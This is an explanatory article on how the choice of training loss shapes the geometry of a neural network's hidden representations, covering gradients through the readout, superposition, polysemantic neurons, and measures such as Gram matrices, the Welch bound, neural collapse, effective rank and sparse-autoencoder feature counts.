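# How the choice of training loss shapes the geometry of a neural network's internal representations

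## How a loss on the outputs reaches the hidden layers

A neural network is a chain of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. The first list describes the input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the words of a sentence, and the last gives the network's answer. All the layers before the last are called hidden layers, and a hidden layer's output for an input is the network's *representation* of that input at that layer. During training, a loss function scores the network's answers, with lower scores for better answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to reduce the loss. No one specifies what the hidden layers should produce. Their representations depend on the data, the architecture and the loss, and two networks with the same architecture and training data can arrange their representations quite differently if they are trained with different losses.

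### From a hidden layer to a score

A hidden layer of width $m$ produces $m$ numbers, so a representation is a vector $h$, a point in $m$-dimensional space with one coordinate per neuron. Researchers usually describe its contents in terms of *features*, properties of the input such as "written in French" or "contains a dog". In the simplest picture each feature $i$ has a direction $w_i$ in that space, and the representation is a sum of directions, each scaled by how strongly its feature is present:

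$$h = \sum_i f_i\, w_i$$

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls such a representation linear. Its stock example is from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the vector for "queen". The values $f_i$ can be arbitrarily nonlinear functions of the pixels or words, because only the last step has to be a sum. There is a lot of evidence that networks store much, though probably not all, of their information this way.

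The *readout* turns the last hidden layer into one score, or *logit*, for each possible answer. It is nearly always a linear map, $z = Uh + b$, in which each answer $k$ has its own readout vector $u_k$ (a row of $U$) and a constant $b_k$, its bias. The logit $z_k = u_k \cdot h + b_k$ is large when $h$ points along $u_k$. Where the network has to choose one answer out of $K$, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one:

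$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Training then uses gradient descent. The gradient measures how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased slightly. For each batch of examples, the algorithm moves every weight a small step against the gradient.

### Four losses

Let $t$ be the target, a list with 1 at each correct answer and 0 elsewhere. *Mean squared error* averages the squared gaps between scores and targets:

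$$L = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (z_k - t_k)^2$$

It is the usual choice for predicting quantities and for reconstructing an input, and it works for classification too. *Softmax cross-entropy* is the standard loss for picking one answer out of many, whether that is the label of an image or the next word of a text. With $c$ as the correct answer,

$$L = -\log p_c = -z_c + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}$$

*Sigmoid cross-entropy* suits inputs that can carry several labels at once. It squashes each logit separately, with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, and treats every output as its own yes-or-no question:

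$$L = -\sum_k \big[t_k\log\sigma(z_k) + (1-t_k)\log(1-\sigma(z_k))\big]$$

A *contrastive loss* needs no labels. It takes a representation $h$, a partner $h^+$ that ought to be close to it (another crop of the same photograph, or the photograph's caption) and a set of unrelated representations $h^-_j$. A common form is

$$L = -\log\frac{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}+\sum_j e^{s(h,h^-_j)/\tau}}$$

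where $s$ is the cosine of the angle between two vectors and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply the loss distinguishes near from far. This is softmax cross-entropy again, except that other representations stand where the readout vectors stood.

Papers use "squared error" for two different losses. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, apply it to the logits, as above, while *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) applies it to the softmax probabilities. The gradient of the second version is also multiplied by the slope of the softmax, which is close to zero when the network assigns almost all the probability to a wrong class. A result about one version therefore may not hold for the other.

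### The path of the gradient

Write $g$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits. The chain rule carries it back through the readout to the last hidden layer:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h} = U^\top g = \sum_k g_k\, u_k$$

The gradient with respect to a representation is a weighted sum of readout vectors, and the loss enters this sum only through the weights $g_k$. For softmax cross-entropy, $g = p - t$, the prediction minus the target. For sigmoid cross-entropy, $g = \sigma(z) - t$, and for mean squared error, $g = \tfrac{2}{K}(z - t)$.

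Yang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Inducing Neural Collapse in Imbalanced Learning*, split the softmax case into two parts. One part pulls $h$ towards the readout vector of the correct class with strength $1 - p_c$, and the other pushes it away from the readout vector of every other class $k$ with strength $p_k$. Each readout vector also moves towards the representations of its own class and away from those of other classes. A single misclassified example therefore moves several readout vectors at once, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out.

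A two-class example shows how the choice of loss can change the direction in which training moves a representation. Suppose the readout vectors are $u_1 = (1,0)$ and $u_2 = (0,1)$, there is no bias, and an input of class 1 has the representation $h = (2,1)$. The logits are then 2 and 1, so the network already classifies the input correctly. Softmax cross-entropy moves $h$ in the direction $(0.27, -0.27)$, further towards class 1 and away from class 2. Mean squared error moves it in a perpendicular direction, $(-1,-1)$, because both logits exceed their targets of 1 and 0. Sigmoid cross-entropy moves it in the direction $(0.12, -0.73)$, mostly away from class 2.

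Squared error is minimized at a finite $h$, here $(1,0)$, but softmax cross-entropy has no finite minimum. Once the right class is ahead, stretching $h$ always lowers the loss a little more, so $h$ keeps growing unless something like weight decay (a penalty on large weights) stops it. In a real network, $h$ is also constrained because the same weights produce the representations of all inputs.

The readout blocks part of $g$ when there are more answers than hidden dimensions, because $U^\top$ then sends many directions in logit space to zero. Language models are the extreme case, with tens of thousands of possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and a few thousand dimensions. In *Lost in Backpropagation*, Godey and Artzi (2026) measured the blocked component in several families of language models and found that it has 95–99% of the length of the whole gradient. Because the two components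 are perpendicular, the one that gets through still has roughly 14–31% of the original length, which fits the cosines of 0.1 to 0.3 that they report between it and the whole gradient.

Godey and Artzi regard this as a serious flaw in how language models train. Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, accepts their geometric account but disputes that the bottleneck is harmful. The blocked component still updates the readout, whose own gradient is $g h^\top$, and when Murugan removed it from that update in a small model, the validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89. When Godey and Artzi trained models with a narrower readout, they reduced the rank of both the readout and the gradient returning through it. Murugan separated the two changes and found that halving the rank of the returning gradient alone raised the loss by 0.06, while halving the rank of the readout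 itself raised it by 0.18. Murugan's models had about two million parameters, compared with two billion in Godey and Artzi's, so the sizes of the effects may not carry over to larger models, but the blocked component updates the readout at any scale because this follows from the algebra.

From the last hidden layer, the gradient continues backwards, multiplied at each layer by that layer's slopes. Kornblith and colleagues trained image classifiers with nine different losses and output penalties, then compared their representations layer by layer using a similarity index that ignores rotation and overall scale. The representations differed consistently between losses only in the last third of the network. All nine objectives used the same labels, though, and I would not assume the same pattern holds for a contrastive loss, which has a different training goal.

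### More features than dimensions

A space of $m$ dimensions has room for at most $m$ directions at right angles to one another. A layer that gives directions to more features than that must let some of them overlap, and the overlap shows up on reading. Measure how far $h$ extends along $w_i$, and the result is

$$w_i\cdot h = \|w_i\|^2 f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j$$

The first term is the signal. The second is *interference*, which comes from every other active feature whose direction is not perpendicular to $w_i$.

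*Superposition* is the storage of more recoverable features than there are dimensions. The definition requires recoverability because any number of directions can fit in a plane. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder reconstruct each feature's value to within a stated error. Whether a feature is recoverable therefore depends on the decoder. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, two on-or-off features stored in one number as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A decoder with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, reads a positive $h$ as feature 1 and a negative $h$ as feature 2, and it fails only when both features are on and cancel. If each feature is on 5% of the time, independently, this decoder accounts for about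 95% of each feature's variance. The best linear decoder accounts for 50%, however rare the features are.

Giving features overlapping directions is worthwhile when the features are rare, because rare features are seldom active together and so seldom interfere. Interference can even help when features tend to occur together. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to compress and reconstruct which words occur in passages of Wikipedia. Words that tend to appear together ended up with overlapping directions, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas".

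### Polysemantic neurons are a different matter

A *polysemantic neuron* responds to several unrelated concepts. Superposition would explain such neurons, since a layer with more features than neurons cannot give each feature its own neuron. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition, so the two terms should not be used interchangeably, as they often are. Suppose two features are stored along the two axes of a plane, so that each neuron responds to one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45°, each neuron responds to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the features don't interfere. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that can multiply $x$ by $y$ using neurons that respond to $x+y$ and $x-y$. These neurons look mixed to anyone expecting an "$x$ neuron", although the network has only two quantities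 to store.

If we rotate every representation by $R$ and change the readout from $U$ to $UR^\top$, the logits stay the same, and so does any loss computed from them. Such a loss can therefore shape the angles between features but can't determine which neurons they line up with. Alignment with neurons must come from something else, such as an activation function or a penalty that acts on each coordinate separately.

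Researchers disagree about how polysemantic real neurons are. An automated project at OpenAI in 2023 found good short explanations for only 5,203 of some 307,000 neurons in the language model GPT-2, about 1.7%. Nick Cammarata, who started that project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, has since changed his mind. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he blames weak tools and faulty architectures for much of the apparent mess, and estimates that about 90% of neurons in one modern language model have one main job, counting positive and negative activations separately. The estimate comes from a preliminary audit and depends on the threshold for "one job". Other recent work supports his view. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, examined what neurons add to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated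 concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a set of features as those extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate features.

Superposition could still occur elsewhere in the same network. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, the running vector that a language model's layers read from and add to, but not in the neurons. A language model's readout acts on the residual stream, so overlap is still an open question where the loss first reaches the hidden layers.

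### Three features in two dimensions

The smallest example with a real choice of arrangement has three features and two hidden dimensions. Exactly one feature is active on each input, with value 1, and each is active equally often. The representation is then simply the direction of the active feature. The readout reuses the feature directions as its own vectors and has no bias, so the score for feature $j$ is $w_j \cdot h$. A perfect readout would give 1 to the active feature and 0 to the other two. Three arrangements are worth comparing:

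| Arrangement | $w_1$, $w_2$, $w_3$ | Scores, feature 1 active | Scores, feature 2 active | Scores, feature 3 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangle | (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | −0.5, 1, −0.5 | −0.5, −0.5, 1 |
| Two kept, one dropped | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 0) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Two sharing a direction | (1, 0), (0, 1), (0, 1) | 1, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

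The triangle gives all three features moderate errors. Dropping one feature leaves the other two perfect. Sharing keeps feature 1 perfect but makes features 2 and 3 indistinguishable to any readout, because both produce the same $h$. (Elhage and colleagues also study pairs at opposite ends of one line, which a readout can tell apart by sign.) Which arrangement a network learns depends on how its loss weighs a few large errors against many small ones.

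The details of the readout matter. A ReLU on the scores would set the triangle's negative entries to zero and make its output exact. Multiplying each score by two thirds and adding a bias of one third would also work, giving scores of exactly 1, 0 and 0. The restriction to one active feature matters too, since the triangle's directions sum to zero when all three are active.

### What an inspector can read

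Someone inspecting this network would typically look for a feature by measuring $h$ along a direction, or change the network's behaviour by adding a direction to $h$. Both methods work in the triangle, with a known error. When features 2 and 3 share a direction, a detector for feature 2 also responds to feature 3, and strengthening one strengthens the other. That is tolerable if the features represent two breeds of dog, but much less so if one represents a question about poisons and the other an intention to use them.

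Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected individual neurons to detect harmful text, to steer a model's behaviour and to help an auditor find behaviours that further training had hidden in it. The neurons were usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples at detecting harmful text, but about as good as trained methods at steering. Shone and Dunlap also tested methods for making a model forget hazardous knowledge, and most appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Failing to find a feature is therefore weak evidence that it is gone. In Shi and colleagues' one-number example, a linear probe misses half the variance of a feature that a ReLU recovers almost completely.

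## Measuring the geometry

Experimenters can measure more of a network's geometry when they know more about its features. In a toy model, they choose the features themselves and can read the directions from the weights. In a trained classifier, they usually have only the class labels, and in a language model they often don't have even those. A similarity index such as centered kernel alignment can show that two losses led to different representations, but experimenters need other measurements to find out how the features are arranged in each.

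### Known features

Write the directions of $n$ features as the columns of a matrix $W$. The *Gram matrix* $G = W^\top W$ is the table of their inner products, $G_{ij} = w_i \cdot w_j$. A diagonal entry is a squared length, close to 1 for a feature that the network stores and close to 0 for one that it has dropped. The off-diagonal entries are the overlaps that cause interference. For three features in two dimensions, the triangle, the dropped feature and the shared direction give

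$$\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad \begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The rows are the scores from the earlier table, because the readout there reuses the feature directions. $G$ doesn't depend on how the directions line up with the neurons, and neither does a loss computed from the logits.

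With many features, the Gram matrix becomes hard to read by eye. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give the example of five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in one plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along a perpendicular axis. Listed in that order, the features produce two neat blocks in $G$. Shuffling the list scatters the blocks, although the geometry is the same. The eigenvalues don't depend on the order: the triangle contributes 3/2 twice and the pair contributes 2 once, with zeros for the rest. (Two features that share a direction would also contribute a 2, so the eigenvalues alone don't settle the arrangement.)

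**Largest overlap.** The simplest summary of $G$ is the largest absolute cosine between any two directions. The *Welch bound* limits how small it can be:

$$\max_{i\neq j}|\cos(w_i,w_j)| \;\geq\; \sqrt{\frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}}$$

If all $n$ directions have length 1, the eigenvalues of $G$ add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are nonzero. The squared entries of $G$ must then add up to at least $n^2/m$. The diagonal accounts for $n$ of this, which leaves at least $n(n-m)/m$ for the $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal entries. Their average square is therefore at least $(n-m)/(m(n-1))$, and so is their largest square.

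For three features in two dimensions the bound is 0.5, which the triangle meets. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that directions meet the bound only when they form an equiangular tight frame, in which every pair overlaps equally and the set covers all dimensions evenly. Such a frame doesn't always exist. For five features in two dimensions the bound is 0.61, but a regular pentagon has a largest overlap of 0.81. The bound is much lower in high dimensions. For ten thousand features in a thousand dimensions, it allows the largest overlap to be as low as about 0.03.

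A low overlap can mean that the network has dropped a feature. The network that drops feature 3 has an overlap of 0, which is below the minimum of 0.5 because that minimum applies only when all three directions have length 1. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so two opposite directions and two identical ones both have an overlap of 1, although a readout can separate only the opposite pair.

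Closeness to the bound isn't evidence of good training either. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) compares the average squared interference under the best linear readout with its theoretical minimum, the square of the Welch bound. Random directions came within 0.05% of the minimum in all seven controls. The 40 published matrices, most of them from sparse autoencoders, were 0.6% to 20% above it. The gap measures how unevenly the features share the space, and it mostly disappeared when the autoencoders were trained on a randomly initialized copy of the model. A claim that a loss produces efficient geometry therefore needs a comparison with the same number of random directions in the same dimension.

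If the readout has its own vectors, each score must also be divided by its signal. Borobia and colleagues, for example, read the triangle with shrunken vectors that give signals of 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05. The largest interference is then 0.05, which appears ten times better than the bound allows, but dividing by the signals brings it back to 0.5.

**Feature dimensionality.** Elhage and colleagues measure the share of a dimension that each feature gets:

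$$D_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i\cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum includes $j=i$, so a feature with a dimension to itself has $D_i = 1$. A dropped feature has $D_i = 0$ by convention. Each feature in an opposite pair has $D_i = 1/(1+1) = 1/2$, and each feature in a triangle has $D_i = 1/(1+\tfrac14+\tfrac14) = 2/3$. In a pentagon, each feature's squared overlaps with the other four add up to 1.5, so $D_i = 1/(1+1.5) = 2/5$.

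*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity capacity and proves that its total over all features can't exceed the number of dimensions. In the running example, the total is 2 for every arrangement, so arrangements differ only in how they divide it among features. The paper also interprets a feature's capacity as the squared correlation between the feature's value and its linear reading.

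That interpretation assumes the features vary independently and by equal amounts. In the running example, exactly one feature is active at a time, and each reading in the triangle correlates perfectly with its feature even though $D_i$ is only 2/3. The formula contains only directions, so it can't reflect which features occur together. It also can't distinguish an opposite pair from a merged one, because squaring removes the sign and both give 1/2.

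**Spread of the error.** To find out which features bear the errors, compute the mean squared error $e_i$ of each feature's output separately, then divide the standard deviation of these errors by their mean:

$$\mathrm{CV} = \frac{\mathrm{sd}(e_1,\dots,e_n)}{\mathrm{mean}(e_1,\dots,e_n)}$$

This *coefficient of variation* is 0 when all features have the same error and grows as the error concentrates on fewer of them. A network that has no error on half its features and the same error on each of the others has a value of 1. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, chose this measure over the standard deviation because the average error varied greatly between the losses they compared. The values for their networks ranged from 0.028 to 0.999, depending on the loss.

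| Arrangement | Largest overlap | Feature dimensionality | Error on each feature | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangle | 0.5 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 | 1/6, 1/6, 1/6 | 0 |
| Two kept, one dropped | 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 1/3 | 1.41 |
| Two sharing a direction | 1 | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.71 |

The errors in the table come from the linear readout, without a bias or a ReLU. A network that always outputs zero makes an error of 1/3 on every feature and gets a coefficient of 0, so a low coefficient doesn't mean that the network has learned anything. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore also compared the size of the errors with what a network could achieve without superposition.

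### Class labels only

Class labels don't identify the features that a network uses to tell classes apart, but they do group the inputs, and the geometry of those groups can be measured. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) introduced measurements for *neural collapse*, the late stage of training in which the representations of each class shrink to a point and these points spread out symmetrically. Let $\mu_k$ be the average last-layer representation of class $k$, and let $\bar\mu_k$ be $\mu_k$ minus the mean over all classes.

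**Scatter.** The within-class covariance $\Sigma_W$ averages $(h-\mu_k)(h-\mu_k)^\top$ over all inputs, and the between-class covariance $\Sigma_B$ averages $\bar\mu_k\bar\mu_k^\top$ over the $K$ classes. The measure of collapse is

$$\frac{1}{K}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W\,\Sigma_B^{+}\big)$$

where $^+$ is the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ only in the directions along which the class means differ. Suppose three class means form a triangle with unit-length corners, and the inputs of each class scatter around their mean with a standard deviation of 0.3 along both axes. Then $\Sigma_W = 0.09\,I$, $\Sigma_B = 0.5\,I$ and the measure is 0.12. If the scatter shrinks to 0.1, the measure drops to about 0.013.

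The pseudoinverse in this score discards within-class scatter in directions along which the class means don't differ. Ten class means differ along at most nine dimensions, so in a layer of width 512, scatter in the remaining 503 adds nothing to the score. The score also improves when a network erases differences within a class, such as those between breeds of dog, even though someone inspecting the network may want to study those differences. Papyan and colleagues computed the score on training images, and a claim about new inputs requires the same calculation on held-out data.

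**Lengths and angles.** The coefficient of variation of the lengths $\|\bar\mu_k\|$ shows whether the class means are equally far from the centre. For the angles, Papyan and colleagues average the distance of each cosine from its value in the most even arrangement, the simplex equiangular tight frame:

$$\underset{k\neq l}{\mathrm{mean}}\;\Big|\cos(\bar\mu_k,\bar\mu_l)+\tfrac{1}{K-1}\Big|$$

Both measures are 0 for the triangle. They are 0.20 and 0.22 for the arrangement with a dropped feature, where the class means are at $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. The third class is still a separate point, so a readout with a bias can recognize it.

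Subtracting the overall mean can hide whether classes overlap. Three class means of equal length on perpendicular axes have no overlap, but after centring, the cosine between each pair is −1/2, the same as for three means spaced 120° apart in a plane. A perfect score can therefore occur with or without superposition. The Gram matrix of the uncentred class means distinguishes the two cases.

**Alignment with the readout.** Let $M$ be the matrix with the centred class means as columns, and $U$ the readout matrix with one row per class. After scaling both to the same overall size, their squared distance is

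$$\left\|\frac{U^\top}{\|U\|_F}-\frac{M}{\|M\|_F}\right\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The distance is 0 when each readout vector points along its own class mean, in proportion to its length. If the readout vectors were the triangle rotated by 30°, it would be 0.27. Papyan and colleagues add a behavioural check, which is the share of test inputs for which the network's answer differs from the class with the nearest mean. A network can pass this check without perfect symmetry, so it doesn't replace the geometric measures.

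### Neither features nor labels

With activations alone, the usual starting point is principal component analysis. It finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the representations vary along them, and the variances are the eigenvalues $\lambda_1 \geq \lambda_2 \geq \dots$ of the covariance matrix. The top $r$ components explain a fraction $\sum_{i\leq r}\lambda_i / \sum_i\lambda_i$ of the variance. The *effective rank* condenses the whole list into a soft count of dimensions. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, study a widely used version, the participation ratio:

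$$\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

If $D$ eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the ratio is $D$. In the running example, the top component explains 50% of the variance for the triangle, 75% when the network drops a feature, and 100% when two features share a direction, so the effective ranks are 2, 1.6 and 1. Another version of effective rank takes the exponential of the entropy of the eigenvalues' shares. It gives 1.75 instead of 1.6 for the second case, so numbers from different papers may not be comparable.

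Measures such as effective rank cannot exceed the width of the layer, even when the layer stores more features than it has dimensions. For example, three features arranged in a triangle in two dimensions have an effective rank of 2. Rare features also contribute little variance, so a network could gain or lose many of them with hardly any change in effective rank.

Small samples make the estimate too low. Chun and colleagues show that for $P$ inputs, $Q$ recorded neurons and a large true value $\gamma$, the usual estimate is approximately

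$$\frac{1}{\text{estimate}} \approx \frac{1}{P}+\frac{1}{Q}+\frac{1}{\gamma}$$

With a thousand inputs, a thousand neurons and a true value of 500, the uncorrected estimate would be about 250. The corrected estimator leaves out the terms that cause this bias, which are the products of an input or neuron with itself. Another version corrects only for the sample of inputs and is meant for cases where every neuron in a layer is recorded.

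Noise, by contrast, raises the participation ratio by spreading across all dimensions. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) considers the noise left over when representations of words are averaged over many contexts. The variance that produces this noise differed by a factor of 700 between training runs, enough to make models appear to differ when they don't. Splitting the contexts into two halves and computing the ratio from the covariance between them corrects for this.

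**Sparse autoencoders.** Counting more features than dimensions requires some way of separating them, such as a sparse autoencoder. This second network expands each $h$ into a longer list of nonnegative numbers $z_i$, the latents, and rebuilds $h$ as a sum of learned directions $d_i$:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(Eh+b),\qquad h \approx \sum_i z_i\,d_i$$

A sparse autoencoder's training loss is the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty $\beta\sum_i z_i$ on the latents, which pushes most of them to zero on any given input. Ideally, each latent then represents one feature.

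In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) turn the latents into a count. Let $p_i$ be latent $i$'s share of the total activation over many inputs. The effective number of features and the degree of superposition are

$$F = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big),\qquad \psi = \frac{F}{m}$$

An autoencoder that recovered the triangle perfectly would have three equally active latents, giving $F = 3$ and $\psi = 1.5$. If one feature is dropped, $F = 2$ and $\psi = 1$. If two features share a direction, one latent carries two thirds of the activation, so $F = 1.89$ and $\psi = 0.94$. Rare and weak latents count for less than common ones, so a layer with a thousand interpretable latents could have an $F$ of only 50. $\psi$ therefore differs from the number of recoverable features per dimension, although both are called superposition.

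Bereska and colleagues tested the measure $\psi$ on 100 toy models that represent 20 features with 5 neurons. They took reference values from each model's weights, then trained autoencoders with 40 latents on its activations. The autoencoder estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the reference values. A simpler measure, based on the sum of squared weights, gave values of 0.1 to 0.7 where the references ranged from 1 to 4. The result supports using $\psi$ to rank networks, but a high correlation doesn't guarantee that the counts are right.

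The measure is unreliable when the autoencoder fails to recover the features correctly. In a second test, Bereska and colleagues used a task with a limited number of meaningful features and increased the number of latents. With a penalty of 0.01, the count kept growing because the autoencoder split single features into several. With penalties of 0.1 and above, the count levelled off, but a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows that allowing the wrong number of active latents also makes an autoencoder learn wrong directions. In its toy models, the learned directions overlapped least when that number was about right, so measuring the overlap may help in choosing the number. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks only under identical autoencoder settings.

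Identical settings may not be enough to compare networks trained with different losses. Doubling every activation multiplies the squared reconstruction error by four but the penalty by only two, so the same $\beta$ constrains the fit less. Since losses differ in how large they let representations grow, the activations first need rescaling to a common average length.

| Question | Measurement | What it requires |
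|---|---|---|
| Which features did the network store, and which ones overlap? | Gram matrix | Feature directions |
| Could the worst-placed pair be further apart? | Largest overlap against the Welch bound | Feature directions of equal length |
| How much room does each feature get? | Feature dimensionality | Feature directions |
| Do a few features bear most of the error? | Coefficient of variation of per-feature error | Outputs and true feature values |
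| Has each class shrunk towards a point? | Within-class against between-class scatter | Activations and labels |
| Are the classes evenly spread? | Equality of lengths and angles | Activations and labels |
| Does the readout match the class means? | Distance between scaled matrices | Activations, labels and readout weights |
| How many dimensions does the layer use? | Variance explained, effective rank | Activations |
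| Which of two networks packs more features into each dimension? | Entropy-based measure $\psi$ | Activations and matched sparse autoencoders |

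## Squared error and higher powers of the error

Squared error is the easiest loss to analyse, and much of the theory of superposition comes from small networks trained with it. Elhage and colleagues introduced the standard network, which compresses $n$ feature values into $m<n$ hidden values, $h = Wx$, and reconstructs them using the transpose of the same matrix and a bias, $x' = W^\top h + b$. Each feature is zero with probability $S$, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each weighted by the feature's importance $I_i$.

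### Feature benefit and interference

With this linear output, the loss behaves like

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1-\|w_i\|^2)^2 \;+\; \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,(w_i\cdot w_j)^2$$

Elhage and colleagues call the left-hand sum *feature benefit* and the right-hand sum *interference*. Feature benefit falls to zero when every feature has a direction of length 1. Squaring removes the sign of an overlap, so an output that should be 0 adds the same loss at −0.5 as at 0.5. When they trained such a network on 20 features of decreasing importance in 5 dimensions, it represented the five most important features in perpendicular directions and dropped the other fifteen, however sparse the features were.

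A ReLU on the output changes this. For inputs with a single active feature of value 1, the loss becomes

$$L_1 = \sum_i I_i\,\big(1-\mathrm{ReLU}(\|w_i\|^2+b_i)\big)^2 + \sum_{i\neq j} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i\cdot w_j+b_j)^2$$

Negative overlaps no longer add to the loss, because the ReLU sets the resulting outputs to zero. A negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps, although it weakens the active feature's output too. Neither mechanism helps when two overlapping features are active together, so the number of features the network stores still depends on sparsity. With five features and two dimensions, the network stored only two features when they were dense. At 80% sparsity it stored four as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon.

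In the one-number example from Shi and colleagues, suppose each of the two features is on with probability $p$. Storing one feature and always answering 0 for the other gives an expected squared error of $p$, while storing both in opposite directions with a ReLU gives $2p^2$. Using opposite directions is therefore better whenever $p$ is below one half. At $p = 5\%$, for example, it reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005. Elhage and colleagues found that the best arrangement switches abruptly as sparsity or relative importance changes.

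In the running example with a ReLU, the triangle is exact when only one feature is active, and so is an arrangement with feature 1 on its own axis and features 2 and 3 at opposite ends of the other. Their errors differ only when features are active together. If two of the three are active, the triangle's summed squared error is 1/2. The other arrangement averages 2/3, because it is exact for two of the three possible pairs and loses both features in the third.

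### A tie under a linear readout

Elhage and colleagues conclude that a linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions. If all the features are equally frequent and important, though, it doesn't lose anything by doing so either.

Take the running example again, with one feature active at a time and the best linear readout without a bias. For the triangle, that readout multiplies the original scores by 2/3. The active feature then gets 2/3 and the others −1/3, so all three outputs are off by 1/3. If the network drops feature 3, its output is off by 1 whenever it is active, and nothing else is ever wrong. If features 2 and 3 share a direction, the best answer is 1/2 for both, so two outputs are off by 1/2 whenever either feature is active. Raise the size of each error to the power $p$, add up the three outputs and average over the three inputs:

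| Arrangement | Error for power $p$ | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=3$ | $p=4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilateral triangle | $3^{1-p}$ | 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 1/27 |
| Two kept, one dropped | $1/3$ | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two sharing a direction | $\tfrac43\,2^{-p}$ | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/12 |

At $p=2$ all three arrangements have the same error. Above 2 the triangle is best, and at $p=4$ its error is one ninth of the error from dropping a feature. Below 2 the order reverses, so dropping a feature is best under absolute error ($p=1$).

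The tie at $p=2$ holds for any number of features. Suppose there are $T$ features, one active at a time and each equally often, and that the encoder $W$ has full rank, meaning that it uses all $D$ hidden dimensions. Write $e_i$ for the input in which feature $i$ is active. A linear readout $A$ gives the output $AWe_i$, and the average summed squared error is

$$L = \frac1T\sum_i\|e_i - AWe_i\|^2 = \frac1T\,\|I-AW\|_F^2$$

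Every row of $AW$ is a combination of the rows of $W$, so it lies in the $D$-dimensional space that they span. The closest it can come to the matching row of the identity matrix $I$ is that row's perpendicular projection onto the space. The readout $A = W^\top(WW^\top)^{-1}$, the pseudoinverse of $W$, achieves this for every row at once and makes $AW$ equal to the projection matrix $P$. Since $I-P$ is also a projection, its squared entries add up to its trace, which is $T-D$. Therefore

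$$\min_A L = \frac{T-D}{T}$$

The result no longer depends on the directions in $W$. Shi and colleagues give the corresponding result for uncorrelated features with equal variance, where the minimum is $T-D$ times that variance.

In the proof, the summed squared error when feature $i$ is active is $1-P_{ii}$. The diagonal entries $P_{ii}$ always add up to $D$, and in the running example they equal the feature dimensionalities from the previous section. Squared error depends only on their total, so it does not determine how the network divides $D$ among the features. A higher power of the error also depends on that division.

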